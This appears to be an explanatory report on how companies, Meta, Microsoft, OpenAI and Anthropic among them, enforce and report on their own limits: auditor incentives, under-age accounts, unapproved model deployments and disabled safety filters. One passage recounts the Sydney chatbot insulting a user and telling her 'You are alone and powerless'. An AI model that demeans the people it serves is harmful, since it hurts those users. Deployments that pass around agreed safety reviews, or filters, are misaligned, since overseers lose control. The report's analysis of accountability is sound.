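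Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Emissions at the plants they audited also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, evidently because honest reports gave some owners a reason to pollute less.

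The experiment is strong evidence that auditors who depend on the companies they check can produce false results, and that changing their incentives can help. It can't show which change mattered most, because the new rules combined random assignment, central payment and repeat checks.

The result is harder to apply to AI companies. The Gujarat auditors knew what to measure and had a numerical legal limit to compare it with. Paying PwC from a central fund would not have made it look at the list of app developers with special access, because nobody had asked it to. An auditor of an AI developer could face the same problem if the developer decides which promises the audit covers and which records the auditor sees.

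Repeat checks also need something that two people can measure separately. They would work well for a cap of 50 organisations, since a second auditor could recount the customers from the access logs, but less well for OpenAI's rule that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" a risk, because two honest auditors could disagree about whether they do. Random assignment needs a large pool of qualified auditors. OpenAI's pilot of outside assessments involves four organisations, and a developer that knows its auditor will be one of four can still try to stay on good terms with all of them.

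## Meta's ban on users under 13, and what its own figures showed

Meta knew far more about how well its ban on users under 13 was working than PwC had known about Facebook's app developers. According to a lawsuit by a coalition of US states, a 2018 internal report estimated that about 4 million under-age Americans were on Instagram. Over the next few years, people reported more than a million suspected under-age accounts, and the states allege that Meta disabled only a fraction of them. Meta disputed the case and settled it in August 2026 for up to about $17 billion.

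### The rule and the children's privacy law

Meta requires users of Instagram and Facebook to be at least 13. It asks for a birthdate at sign-up and rejects anyone who admits to being younger. It has also said it deactivates accounts it suspects belong to younger children, according to MediaPost's *Meta 'Frequently' Collected Data From Known Children, States Allege*.

The age of 13 comes from a federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). A website or app may not collect personal data from a child under 13 without a parent's consent. It must also tell the parent what it collects and verify that the person consenting is the parent. A company can avoid this work by banning children under 13, if the ban keeps them out.

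COPPA covers services aimed at children and companies that actually know a user is under 13, so the obligations of a general-audience service depend largely on what the company knows. Suppose Maya, who is 11, enters a false birth year and opens an Instagram account. She has broken Meta's rule, but Meta doesn't know. Then a neighbour reports the account, and a reviewer finds a photo of Maya's eleventh birthday cake. If Meta leaves the account open after that, it is breaching its own limit, and if it keeps collecting her data, it is probably breaking the law too.

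This gives a company a reason not to look too closely at children's ages, because anything it learns could become evidence against it. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told a jury in August 2026 that the attitude at Instagram was "don't ask, don't tell" (Ortutay, 2026, *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*). The states similarly alleged that Meta's researchers took pains to avoid discovering under-age users in their studies.

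### What the states found in Meta's records

When the states sued in October 2023, most of the passages about children's privacy were blacked out. A month later, a largely unredacted version of the complaint became public. It contained these figures about Instagram:

| Period | Figure in the complaint |
|---|---|
| 2015, estimated in a 2018 internal report | About 4 million US users under 13, roughly 30% of all American 10- to 12-year-olds |
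| Early 2019 to mid-2023 | More than 1.1 million reports of users under 13 |
| 2021 | More than 402,000 such reports, and fewer than 164,000 accounts disabled for possibly belonging to a child under 13 |
| At various times | A backlog of up to 2.5 million accounts awaiting action |

The complaint also describes charts of Instagram's "penetration" among 11- and 12-year-olds, and results from age-estimation software that marked millions of accounts as belonging to children under 13. In an internal chat message quoted by Courthouse News, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wrote that tweens wanted Instagram "and they lie about their age to get it now". He described a strategy, paused at the time, of letting them download the main app and adapting it to their age.

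Some of the allegations concern particular children. In one, employees who learned of a possible under-age user discussed by email how to speak to the child's mother so that she would consent to data collection. The states argued that this coaching did not meet COPPA's requirements, because Meta had not given her the required notice or verified that she was the parent.

The complaint says staff presented a report on the 4 million users to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in 2018, so someone with the power to act knew about the problem by then at the latest. Parents and teachers already knew that many children used Instagram, but the public didn't learn of Meta's own estimate until November 2023, more than five years after the report and eight years after the period it described.

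In September 2021, Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, told a Senate subcommittee that the company removed under-age accounts when it found them and had removed 600,000 in the previous three months. Mosseri told the same subcommittee that December that children under 13 were not permitted on Instagram. Both statements described the policy accurately but did not indicate how many children were still using the app.

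Davis's figure is hard to reconcile with the complaint's figure of fewer than 164,000 accounts disabled in all of 2021. The two figures probably cover different sets of accounts. The complaint's may include only accounts that Meta disabled after someone reported them, while Davis's larger figure may also include accounts that Meta found itself.

Meta said the complaint "mischaracterizes our work using selective quotes and cherry-picked documents" and that the company had more than 30 tools to support teenagers and their parents. The states chose which documents to cite, so selective quotation is a real risk. That objection is stronger against the chat message than against the counts of reports and disabled accounts, though the counts also need careful reading.

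### How each metric can mislead

The number of reports may have little to do with how many children under 13 are on the service. Several people may report the same child, and a teenager may report a 15-year-old classmate as under 13 out of spite. Probably no one reports most under-age users, because the people who know their age are their friends and family.

An awkward reporting tool can also reduce the number of complaints a company receives without reducing the number of children on its service. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) announced that Meta's measures for enforcing its minimum age did not seem to be effective. According to The Paypers' *EU finds Meta in breach of DSA over minor access failures*, the tool for reporting an under-age user took up to seven clicks to reach and was not pre-filled with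 the user's details, and reports often led to no follow-up. These findings are preliminary.

Removals measure how much enforcement a company has done. A total of 600,000 could be most of the under-age accounts or a small part of them. A child who loses an account can open another the same afternoon with a different birth year. Removals may also rise because more children are joining.

Meta's figures for 2021 imply that it disabled at most 41 accounts for every 100 reports. If many of the reports were duplicates or mistakes, Meta may still have handled the genuine ones reasonably well. Finding out would require rechecking a random sample of the rejected reports.

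A backlog shows that a company is identifying suspicious accounts faster than it is dealing with them. This is awkward for the company because it already has a reason to suspect every account in the queue. However, managers can shrink a backlog by telling reviewers to close cases quickly or by making the software flag fewer accounts, so an empty queue could mean either that reviewers have caught up or that the company has stopped looking for suspicious accounts.

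The most useful metric is prevalence, the share of all active accounts that belong to children under 13, which the other metrics don't show. But a company has to estimate it, and an old estimate may no longer be accurate. Meta's 2018 report, for example, gave a figure for 2015.

Béjar testified that there were "no goals, no metrics" for detecting and checking users suspected of being under 13, even though he had found tens of thousands of them in his own research. This seems to contradict the complaint's charts and estimates. Both could be right if Meta measured how many children were on Instagram but never set a target for removing them. In that case, the number could grow without anyone failing to meet a target, as usually happens when a company drifts past a limit.

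It matters which figures a company publishes, because it can truthfully announce a safety tool that almost nobody uses. Another Instagram feature, "Take a Break", prompted teenagers to stop after a long period of scrolling, but they had to switch it on first. George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on teenagers' well-being at Instagram, testified that only about one in 600 teenagers (0.165%) did, according to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*. At the trial, the states accused Mosseri of promoting the feature in public despite its very low use (Michigan Public, 2026).

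### Estimating how many under-age users remain

Under-age users are harder for a company to count than customers capped at 50 organisations, because most of them have lied about their age. But the company can estimate their total number by carefully checking a random sample of accounts. The numbers below are invented.

A social network has 100 million active accounts. It picks 2,000 at random, and trained reviewers judge each user's age from photos, birthday messages and other clues. They conclude that 60 of the users are under 13. The estimated prevalence is 3% (60 out of 2,000), which would mean 3 million under-age accounts across the network.

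Another random sample would probably contain a slightly different number of children. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. The company first works out the standard error, which describes how much the result typically varies from sample to sample:

√(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.0038, or 0.38 percentage points

The company then takes 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.75 percentage points, on either side of the estimate. This gives an interval of 2.25% to 3.75%, or 2.25 million to 3.75 million accounts. If the company repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true figure.

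If the company removed 500,000 under-age accounts over the following year and announced this in a press release, it would have removed about a sixth of the estimated total, or between 13% and 22% allowing for the uncertainty in the sample. At least three-quarters of the under-age accounts that existed at the start of the year would not have been removed.

The total can still rise, because children keep joining. It also falls without any effort from the company whenever a user turns 13. A full account of the year might look like this:

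| Change during the year | Under-age accounts |
|---|---|
| At the start | 3.0 million |
| Company removes accounts | −0.5 million |
| Users turn 13 | −1.0 million |
| Under-age children join | +1.8 million |
| At the end | 3.3 million |

Meta removed half a million accounts belonging to children under 13, but it ended the year with 300,000 more of them than it started with. Twice as many accounts dropped out of the total because their users turned 13 as because Meta removed them.

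A second sample of 2,000 accounts probably wouldn't reveal this increase, although a sample that size is enough to show that there are millions of under-age accounts. A rise from 3% to 3.3% is much smaller than the margin of error, so the company could honestly report that it had found no significant change. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the company would need to check about 53,000 accounts each year.

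The interval also covers only sampling error, and the reviewers will misjudge some ages. If they mistake one in every hundred older users for a child under 13, about 20 of the 60 accounts they identified belong to users who are 13 or older. If they also miss a third of the children under 13, the two errors cancel out and the true figure is still 3%. The company could estimate these error rates by testing its reviewers on accounts whose owners' ages it has verified.

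Anyone checking such a figure also needs to know how the company chose the accounts. Sampling from reported accounts would turn up far too many children, while sampling only from users who gave their age as 13 to 17 would miss every child who claimed to be an adult.

### Cross-check and Frances Haugen's disclosure

Most of what the public knows about Meta's internal figures comes from documents the company did not choose to release. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager who was leaving Facebook, copied thousands of internal pages and gave them to US authorities and to *The Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing articles based on them that September. Legal protection for people who disclose documents this way varies a good deal.

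The first article described a programme called cross-check. Facebook had said publicly that its rules applied to everyone equally. Software or a moderator could immediately remove an ordinary user's post if it appeared to break the rules, but a post by someone on the cross-check list usually stayed up until more experienced staff had looked at it. Some users were exempt from certain penalties.

Facebook created the programme to prevent embarrassing mistakes, such as deleting a president's legitimate post, which was sensible because a wrong decision about a prominent account can affect millions of readers. But the list grew through many separate decisions, reaching at least 5.8 million users by 2020. The *Journal* reported that most employees could add people to it, and that a 2019 audit found at least 45 teams involved in granting exemptions. An internal review in 2019 concluded that the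 favouritism was "not publicly defensible".

Facebook had also given a misleading impression of the programme's size to its Oversight Board, which it set up to review its content decisions. The board asked about cross-check while considering Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump. In June 2021 Facebook replied that the programme applied to "a small number of decisions". That may have been true as a proportion of the millions of moderation decisions Facebook makes each day, but someone who read only that answer would hardly have guessed that the list contained millions of people.

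After the *Journal*'s article, the board said that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. Facebook accepted that its wording could seem misleading. It defended cross-check as a safeguard against mistakes but acknowledged that some criticism was fair, and asked the board to review the programme. In December 2022, the board reported that cross-check seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights. It also reported that the extra review took more than five days on average, during which a harmful post could reach most of its audience.

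Haugen's documents also included research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. The *Journal*'s reports about it prompted a group of state attorneys general to investigate, and the 2023 lawsuit resulted partly from that investigation. The under-13 figures therefore became public after a leak on a related subject led state officials to use their legal powers to obtain more records.

According to Platformer, Meta sharply reduced its internal research and shared much less data with outsiders after Haugen's revelations. A company that stops measuring a problem has fewer embarrassing documents that could leak, but its managers also learn less about what is going wrong.

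### What the court decided before the trial

The lawsuit accused Meta of designing addictive features, misleading the public about their dangers and collecting young children's data without their parents' consent. Much of the argument over the last claim was about what Meta "actually" knew.

Meta could argue that it knew children were among its users without knowing which users they were, since an estimate that 30% of American 10- to 12-year-olds use Instagram doesn't identify any of them. In February 2026, it told the court that the states could not show it had "actual knowledge" that certain users whose data it had used to train AI models were under 13, according to MLex's *Meta says US states can't show COPPA violations in product liability case* (2026). The states had a stronger answer where Meta had evidence about an individual account, such as a report from a user or a result from its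 age-estimation software, although a report can be wrong and the software gives only a probability.

In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled partly for the states, finding that Meta had not met COPPA's requirements on notice and parental consent, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Loses Bid to Dismiss States’ Claims That Facebook, Instagram Addict Children* (2026). But she left a jury to decide whether Meta had to comply with COPPA at all, as Daily Journal's *Judge finds Meta violated child privacy law but leaves key COPPA question* explained.

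The trial of the claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey began in Oakland on 18 August. It lasted just over a week.

### The settlement of August 2026

On 26 August, Meta and the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and several US territories announced a settlement. The judge approved it and entered the consent judgment the same day. She was concerned that teenagers might find ways round the new parental controls, and asked what would happen to those whose parents couldn't or wouldn't supervise them. But she said she would not prolong such complex litigation "for a tweak", according to the Daily Journal.

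Meta did not admit wrongdoing. Because the trial stopped, the jury never decided whether COPPA applied to Instagram. The figures come from Meta's own records, but the claim that the company broke the law by leaving the accounts open remains an allegation.

Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). The final amount depends on whether competitors such as YouTube and TikTok accept similar terms, which the judge doubted because they are not parties to the case. Meta puts the total at about $18 billion, which apparently includes a separate settlement with Texas, according to Ortutay and Chan's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

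The maximum payment is a little over 8% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, but Meta will pay over ten years, so the annual cost is less than 1% of that revenue. The payment covers much more than under-age accounts. It also resolves the states' claims over Cambridge Analytica, seven years after the FTC settled with Facebook.

Most of the new rules concern teenagers who are allowed to use the apps. They include a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. For younger children, Meta must introduce "robust age assurance measures" and identify and remove users under 13, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The settlement also bars Meta from making false or misleading statements about its safety features. Meta has six months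 to change its products, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), so the deadline falls in late February 2027.

Minnesota's attorney general predicted that the age checks would stop children from getting around the ban. That may be optimistic, because a child can use an older sibling's face or identity card. Checks that require more than a birthdate should still stop some children who now get in by entering a false one.

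An independent auditor will monitor whether Meta makes the changes and whether they work. The auditor will have broad access to information, will report regularly and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Under the 2012 consent order, by contrast, Facebook kept most of its assessor's reports unless the FTC asked for them. The new arrangement should make it harder for Meta to keep private any serious problem the auditor finds.

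California's summary says that Meta will "bring on" the auditor. If that means Meta chooses and pays the firm, the auditor will have some of the same incentives as the pollution auditors in Gujarat. The summary also says that Meta must now answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, but it gives no numerical target for under-age accounts. The auditor could check a random sample of accounts every year and publish the estimated prevalence of under-age accounts next to the number removed.

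## OpenAI's limits at Microsoft: the India test of GPT-4 and the Pentagon's access

Meta enforced its age limit on its own apps, but OpenAI's limits also had to hold at Microsoft. Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI, supplied the computers on which OpenAI developed its models, and sold access to those models through its cloud service, Azure. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on members of the public in India before OpenAI had released it, reportedly without the approval that the two companies had agreed to require. In 2023, according to the magazine WIRED, the US Defense Department experimented with OpenAI's models through Azure while OpenAI's policy banned military use.

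The India test looks like a breach of a release gate. The Pentagon's access is harder to classify, because OpenAI's ban may never have covered Microsoft's customers.

### The joint Deployment Safety Board

In a document for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft said that it and OpenAI had together defined capability thresholds for new models. A model that reached one needed a review by a joint body called the Deployment Safety Board before its "first release or downstream deployment." AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, dates the document to 26 October 2023 in its entry *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*.

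Staff from both companies wrote up how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. Their evidence could include attempts to make the model misbehave and outside evaluations. Microsoft then ran a separate review of the finished product, because a search engine can have filters that the model alone lacks.

Microsoft wrote that the companies had set up the joint process in 2021, well before any law required one, and had used it to review GPT-4. But the process seems to have been only a procedure. If the published accounts of the India test are right, nothing in the software stopped Microsoft from giving users a model without the board's approval.

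### Who knew about the India test

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Microsoft tests a GPT-4 version of its Bing search engine with users in India |
| 23 November 2022 | A user in India complains on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney |
| By early 2023 | The joint safety board learns of the test, according to a former OpenAI employee |
| February 2023 | An outsider finds the forum post, and Microsoft says it has tested a chat feature in India since late 2020 |
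| Before November 2023 | An OpenAI employee tells one of the company's directors about the test |
| June 2024 | The former employee makes his allegation public, and Microsoft denies that the test used any OpenAI model |
| 2025 | *The Wall Street Journal* reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval |
| April 2026 | *The New Yorker* reports the same, and Microsoft confirms that it used GPT-4 |

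The forum complaint came from a user, Deepa Gupta. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) recounts that Sydney turned rude when Gupta compared it to a robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are alone and powerless." Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. According to Semafor, the support agent on the forum didn't understand the problem and asked whether it was about Bing.

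Three months later Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Microsoft had the warning on its own website, but the support agent apparently knew nothing about the test, and the people running it didn't see the complaint.

Ben Schmidt of the data-mapping firm Nomic drew attention to the post on 20 February 2023. Microsoft had launched its new Bing chatbot in the United States earlier that month, and it was already in the news for telling a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him. Mollman could not confirm that Gupta's exchange was genuine, but the replies resembled those American users were getting.

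The post showed outsiders that Microsoft had run a test, but not which model it had used. Microsoft's explanation suggested that the model was not GPT-4. It said Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. The testing may well have begun that way, since GPT-4 did not exist in 2020, but the explanation does not establish which model Indian users were talking to two years later. Outsiders also could not look up whether a safety board had approved anything.

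### What OpenAI's directors heard

Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that an independent director learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had attended without mentioning it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says that *The New Yorker*, drawing on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, identified the director as Tasha McCauley.

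It is less clear what Altman knew. *OpenAI #12*, a newsletter by thezvi that is highly critical of Altman, lists the episode as a breach that he allowed and then kept from the directors. But according to Madhyamam's summary of *The New Yorker*, Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership at the time. If so, Altman may have had nothing to report at the meeting. The summary also says that OpenAI had advised against the test, so someone there, perhaps below the leadership, must have known of the plan. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, OpenAI also urged Microsoft to go slowly with the wider launch of GPT-4 in Bing, but Microsoft went ahead.

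The directors also had trouble finding out about other approvals. In winter 2022 Altman told them that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from a book by *Journal* reporter Keach Hagey.

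Another dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Windows Central describes a screenshot in which Altman apparently told a colleague that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for a joint review. The company's top lawyer denied giving that advice. Skipping the review may have been defensible if Turbo was close enough to a model the board had already approved. Even so, a senior executive should have been able to look up whether the rule required a review without relying on a colleague's account of the lawyers' advice.

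These accounts come largely from people who were in conflict with Altman, and they bear on whether he was honest with his directors. On the narrower question of how the gate worked, they all describe directors who depended on what someone chose to tell them.

### Allegation, denial and confirmation

The allegation became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned that April, spoke to *The New York Times* (the NZ Herald also carried the story). Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft started the test without the safety board's approval. He added that the board found out through reports of Bing behaving strangely and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more widely.

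His evidence was second-hand. As to which model was tested, he could say only that some OpenAI employees believed it was GPT-4. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw replied that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Shaw said Microsoft first released GPT-4-based technology in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it.

Microsoft's denial was effective. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft denied it, and warned that readers hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed. It was reasonable for readers in 2024 to doubt the story, since they had to weigh an anonymous belief against a flat denial from the company that ran the test.

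Fear of losing money may help to explain why nobody had spoken publicly before. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who left in about spring 2023, wrote in a post reproduced by Fortune (2024) that he signed only to avoid losing his vested equity, the shares he had already earned. The agreement also barred him from revealing that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. The company dropped the clause in 2024 after the news site Vox reported on it.

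Microsoft changed its account in April 2026, after *The New Yorker* published its investigation. The company confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam. The investigation was out by 6 April, when Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) discussed it. The allegation became public about 18 months after Gupta's complaint, and Microsoft confirmed it nearly two years after that.

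Microsoft's confirmation establishes which model it used, but not whether the safety board had approved the test. The evidence that the board hadn't comes from Kokotajlo, the insiders who spoke to the *Journal*, and *The New Yorker*'s interviews and documents. Shaw's statement also fits their account, since the only approval he mentioned was for a release in early 2023, and he mentioned it while denying that GPT-4 had been used earlier.

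Microsoft would have a weak argument if it called the India test a limited experiment and said that the "first release" came later. The rule, at least as Microsoft described it in 2023, also covered "downstream deployment", and the people in India were ordinary users who, according to *The New Yorker*, didn't know they were talking to GPT-4.

One could also argue that the safety board did not yet exist, because Shaw referred to a "predecessor", but Microsoft had said earlier that the joint board's processes dated from 2021. The body may only have changed its name or membership. Unless the earlier body had different rules, Microsoft needed a joint approval in 2022 and probably didn't have one.

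Nobody appears to have been penalised. Hilton told *The New Yorker* that the incident was "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft limited the length of Bing conversations in February 2023, but only after the chatbot's behaviour had made headlines in the United States. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, may have been right when he said then that such problems would be "impossible to discover in the lab", but users in India had reported a very similar one the previous November.

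### OpenAI's military ban and the Azure route

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* quotes this wording in its account of WIRED's March 2026 report.

Unnamed sources told WIRED that the Pentagon had experimented with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in 2023. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the service became available to the US government that year and said that Microsoft's own terms of service applied to it. The spokesperson did not say exactly when the Pentagon gained access, but noted that the service was not approved for "top secret" work until 2025. Microsoft has therefore confirmed that the service was available to the government while OpenAI's ban was in force, but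 the claim that the Pentagon used it then rests on the unnamed sources.

Suppose two Pentagon analysts wanted help summarising reports in 2023. One opened a ChatGPT account and so accepted OpenAI's usage policy. The other used Azure OpenAI, which Microsoft ran and sold, and accepted Microsoft's terms. Both used an OpenAI model, but only the first had agreed to OpenAI's rules.

The second analyst could have broken OpenAI's ban only if Microsoft's terms repeated it. If OpenAI's contract with Microsoft required those terms to include the ban and Microsoft left it out, Microsoft broke the contract. If the contract let Microsoft set its own rules for its customers, there was no breach. In its reply, Microsoft cited its own terms and did not say that it had enforced OpenAI's, which suggests that it was free to set its own rules. On the evidence so far, the ban probably never covered access through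 Azure.

Microsoft also seems to handle risky uses through extra review rather than a ban. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, written later for the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), describes "sensitive uses", which include those that could affect people's physical safety or human rights. Staff must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI about such a use and take extra steps. Under a rule like this, a military project might go ahead after closer review, whereas OpenAI's policy appeared to rule it out.

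The ban could still mislead the public. Someone who read that OpenAI prohibited military use would probably have assumed that the rule also applied when OpenAI's partners sold the model. Facebook's "service providers" defence relied on a similarly obscure distinction.

The ban's meaning was unclear even for OpenAI's own customers. The policy listed "military and warfare" under physical harm, so it could be read as forbidding only combat use and allowing tasks such as summarising reports, or as excluding armed forces altogether. In May 2023 journalists asked OpenAI about the use of ChatGPT by a military intelligence agency, and the company would not answer, according to The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023).

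OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" in January 2024 without announcing the change. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported it within days. The change came after the Pentagon experiments that WIRED described.

Outsiders would have struggled to find the Azure route in public records. Fortune (2024) pointed out that OpenAI's defence work may not appear in lists of government contracts, because the main contractor is often a partner firm. In August 2024, for example, Microsoft and the data company Palantir announced that they would offer US defence and intelligence agencies AI services, including GPT-4, in classified settings, an arrangement that a search for contracts with OpenAI could have missed.

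OpenAI now deals with the Pentagon directly. It agreed to a pilot worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and in February 2026 it announced a deal to deploy its models in classified environments. A direct contract lets OpenAI write and enforce its own limits, but the public won't necessarily learn what they are. In September, The Intercept (2026) reported that it had found no description of the kinds of request the Pentagon wanted OpenAI's models to refuse as rarely as possible.

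### A log of approvals and a contract that passes the limit on

In a 2024 statement reprinted in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Hilton wrote that the public has "no good way" to tell whether an AI company is keeping its commitments. OpenAI's own directors were hardly better placed to tell in the India case. A shared log that matched each deployment to an approval would have helped them. The log entries below are invented.

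| Model version | Users | Safety board's approval | First outside user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preview group in the US | 3 October | 10 October | In order |
| 1 | Search users in India | None | 2 November | Alert |
| 2 | Preview group in the US | None | 5 December | Alert |

Each row needs its own approval, because permission to show version 1 to a small American group doesn't cover a different country or a changed model. The case in the third row resembles the disputes over GPT-4 Turbo and the three enhancements. Toner could have checked a log like this in a minute.

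The dates of first use have to come from the servers, because a team that skips the review can also skip a log that staff fill in by hand. For the India test, those servers were presumably Microsoft's, so OpenAI would have needed a right to see the data. It would also have needed to send the alerts to someone who could stop a deployment. If Kokotajlo's account is right, the safety board learned of the India test and let the rollout continue, so a faster alert to the same people might have changed nothing.

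Sending alerts to the directors as well would have reduced that risk. In May 2024 OpenAI announced a board Safety and Security Committee, which oversees major model releases (OpenAI, 2025). The committee can question a partner's launch only if it knows about the launch.

To detect the Pentagon's use of Azure, OpenAI needed what lawyers call a flow-down clause, requiring Microsoft to put the military ban into its own customer contracts. A log of safety approvals would not have revealed that use, because the safety board reviewed models and the dispute was over who the customers were. A second clause could have required Microsoft to tell OpenAI whenever a defence agency asked for access, and to report regularly how many such customers it had. OpenAI would then have learned of the conflict when the Pentagon applied, and could have refused, granted an exception or changed the policy openly.

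Microsoft would have had reasons to resist. It had paid for much of OpenAI's work and wanted to sell to the government, and some defence customers don't allow a supplier to reveal what they buy. Reporting the number of military customers without naming them would have partly met that last objection. If OpenAI could not get even that, it could have stated in its usage policy that the ban did not apply to people who used its models through Microsoft.

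## Anthropic's missed commitments and the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

An OpenAI director learned of the India test from an employee after a board meeting. Anthropic has a written procedure for employees to report breaches. It has published several of its own lapses, but outsiders found others first. In May 2025 a journalist noticed that an early promise had disappeared from the company's safety framework. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors were using Mythos Preview, a model it had reserved for approved organisations.

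### How staff report a suspected breach

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, staff can report a suspected breach anonymously or by name, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive outside that officer's chain of command. If the report is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, notes that the channel covers only breaches of the framework, not other misconduct. When AIWI reviewed the procedure, the officer was Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist.

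The company must then investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, and document the report and its findings. The framework doesn't name an investigator, but the officer's duties include addressing these reports. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company rejected. The board hears sooner only if the company confirms a breach and decides that it involves a material safety risk.

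Suppose an engineer reports on 5 January that a team skipped a required test, and Anthropic confirms this but considers the risk minor. The directors may not hear about it until the next quarterly update, which could be almost three months away. The officer who helps judge the risk may also have approved the deployment.

In February 2026 Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This should help because the framework's wording is often open to dispute. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns. Any such agreement must let them disclose that it exists, unlike the one OpenAI asked departing employees to sign.

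### Lapses that Anthropic reported itself

Anthropic found four lapses in its October 2024 review of its first year under the framework. Two were the evaluations that ran three days late and the tests that lacked basic techniques. The other two involved unclear procedures. Anthropic had replaced the tasks it used to measure how well a model works on its own without updating the policy, which on one reading it should have done. In another area, its tests could not establish a safety margin mentioned in the policy. That margin was meant to leave room for a sixfold scale-up between a warning sign and real danger.

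Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. In three cases, it responded partly by rewriting the rule. It lengthened the interval between evaluations, resolved the ambiguity about the tasks, and noted that it could not yet measure the margin with confidence. These changes may have been sensible, but they show that a company that finds its own breach can choose whether to change its conduct or the limit.

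The lapses Anthropic reported in August 2026 were much more serious. Since February, the framework has required a Risk Report every three to six months, which must describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous report. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months from May 2025 it had not run its blocking filters against biological weapons on traffic from outside workers who rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) puts the number of workers at about 50,000. Vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic concluded that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of those vendors.

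The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off the filters. It also stopped the system from recording which conversations the filters would have flagged, so reviewers never received the alerts that might have exposed the problem.

To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message people had sent in those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, although the staff would have missed any harmful conversation that Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

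The gap looks like a breach. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the filters, but it had said it would vet them itself, and nobody seems to have decided to exempt these workers. Anthropic took about eleven months to detect the gap, and the public learned of it about fifteen months after it began.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low". It now says the rating should have been "low", because the analysis left out the platforms these workers used. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed another section of the report and saw some non-public material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its finding that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

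Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to account, could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not. Anthropic did have its own Mythos 5 model compare a draft of the report with internal messages and documents, and published the result. The model's review described one section as too reassuring and criticised Anthropic for blacking out the whole account of an informative incident.

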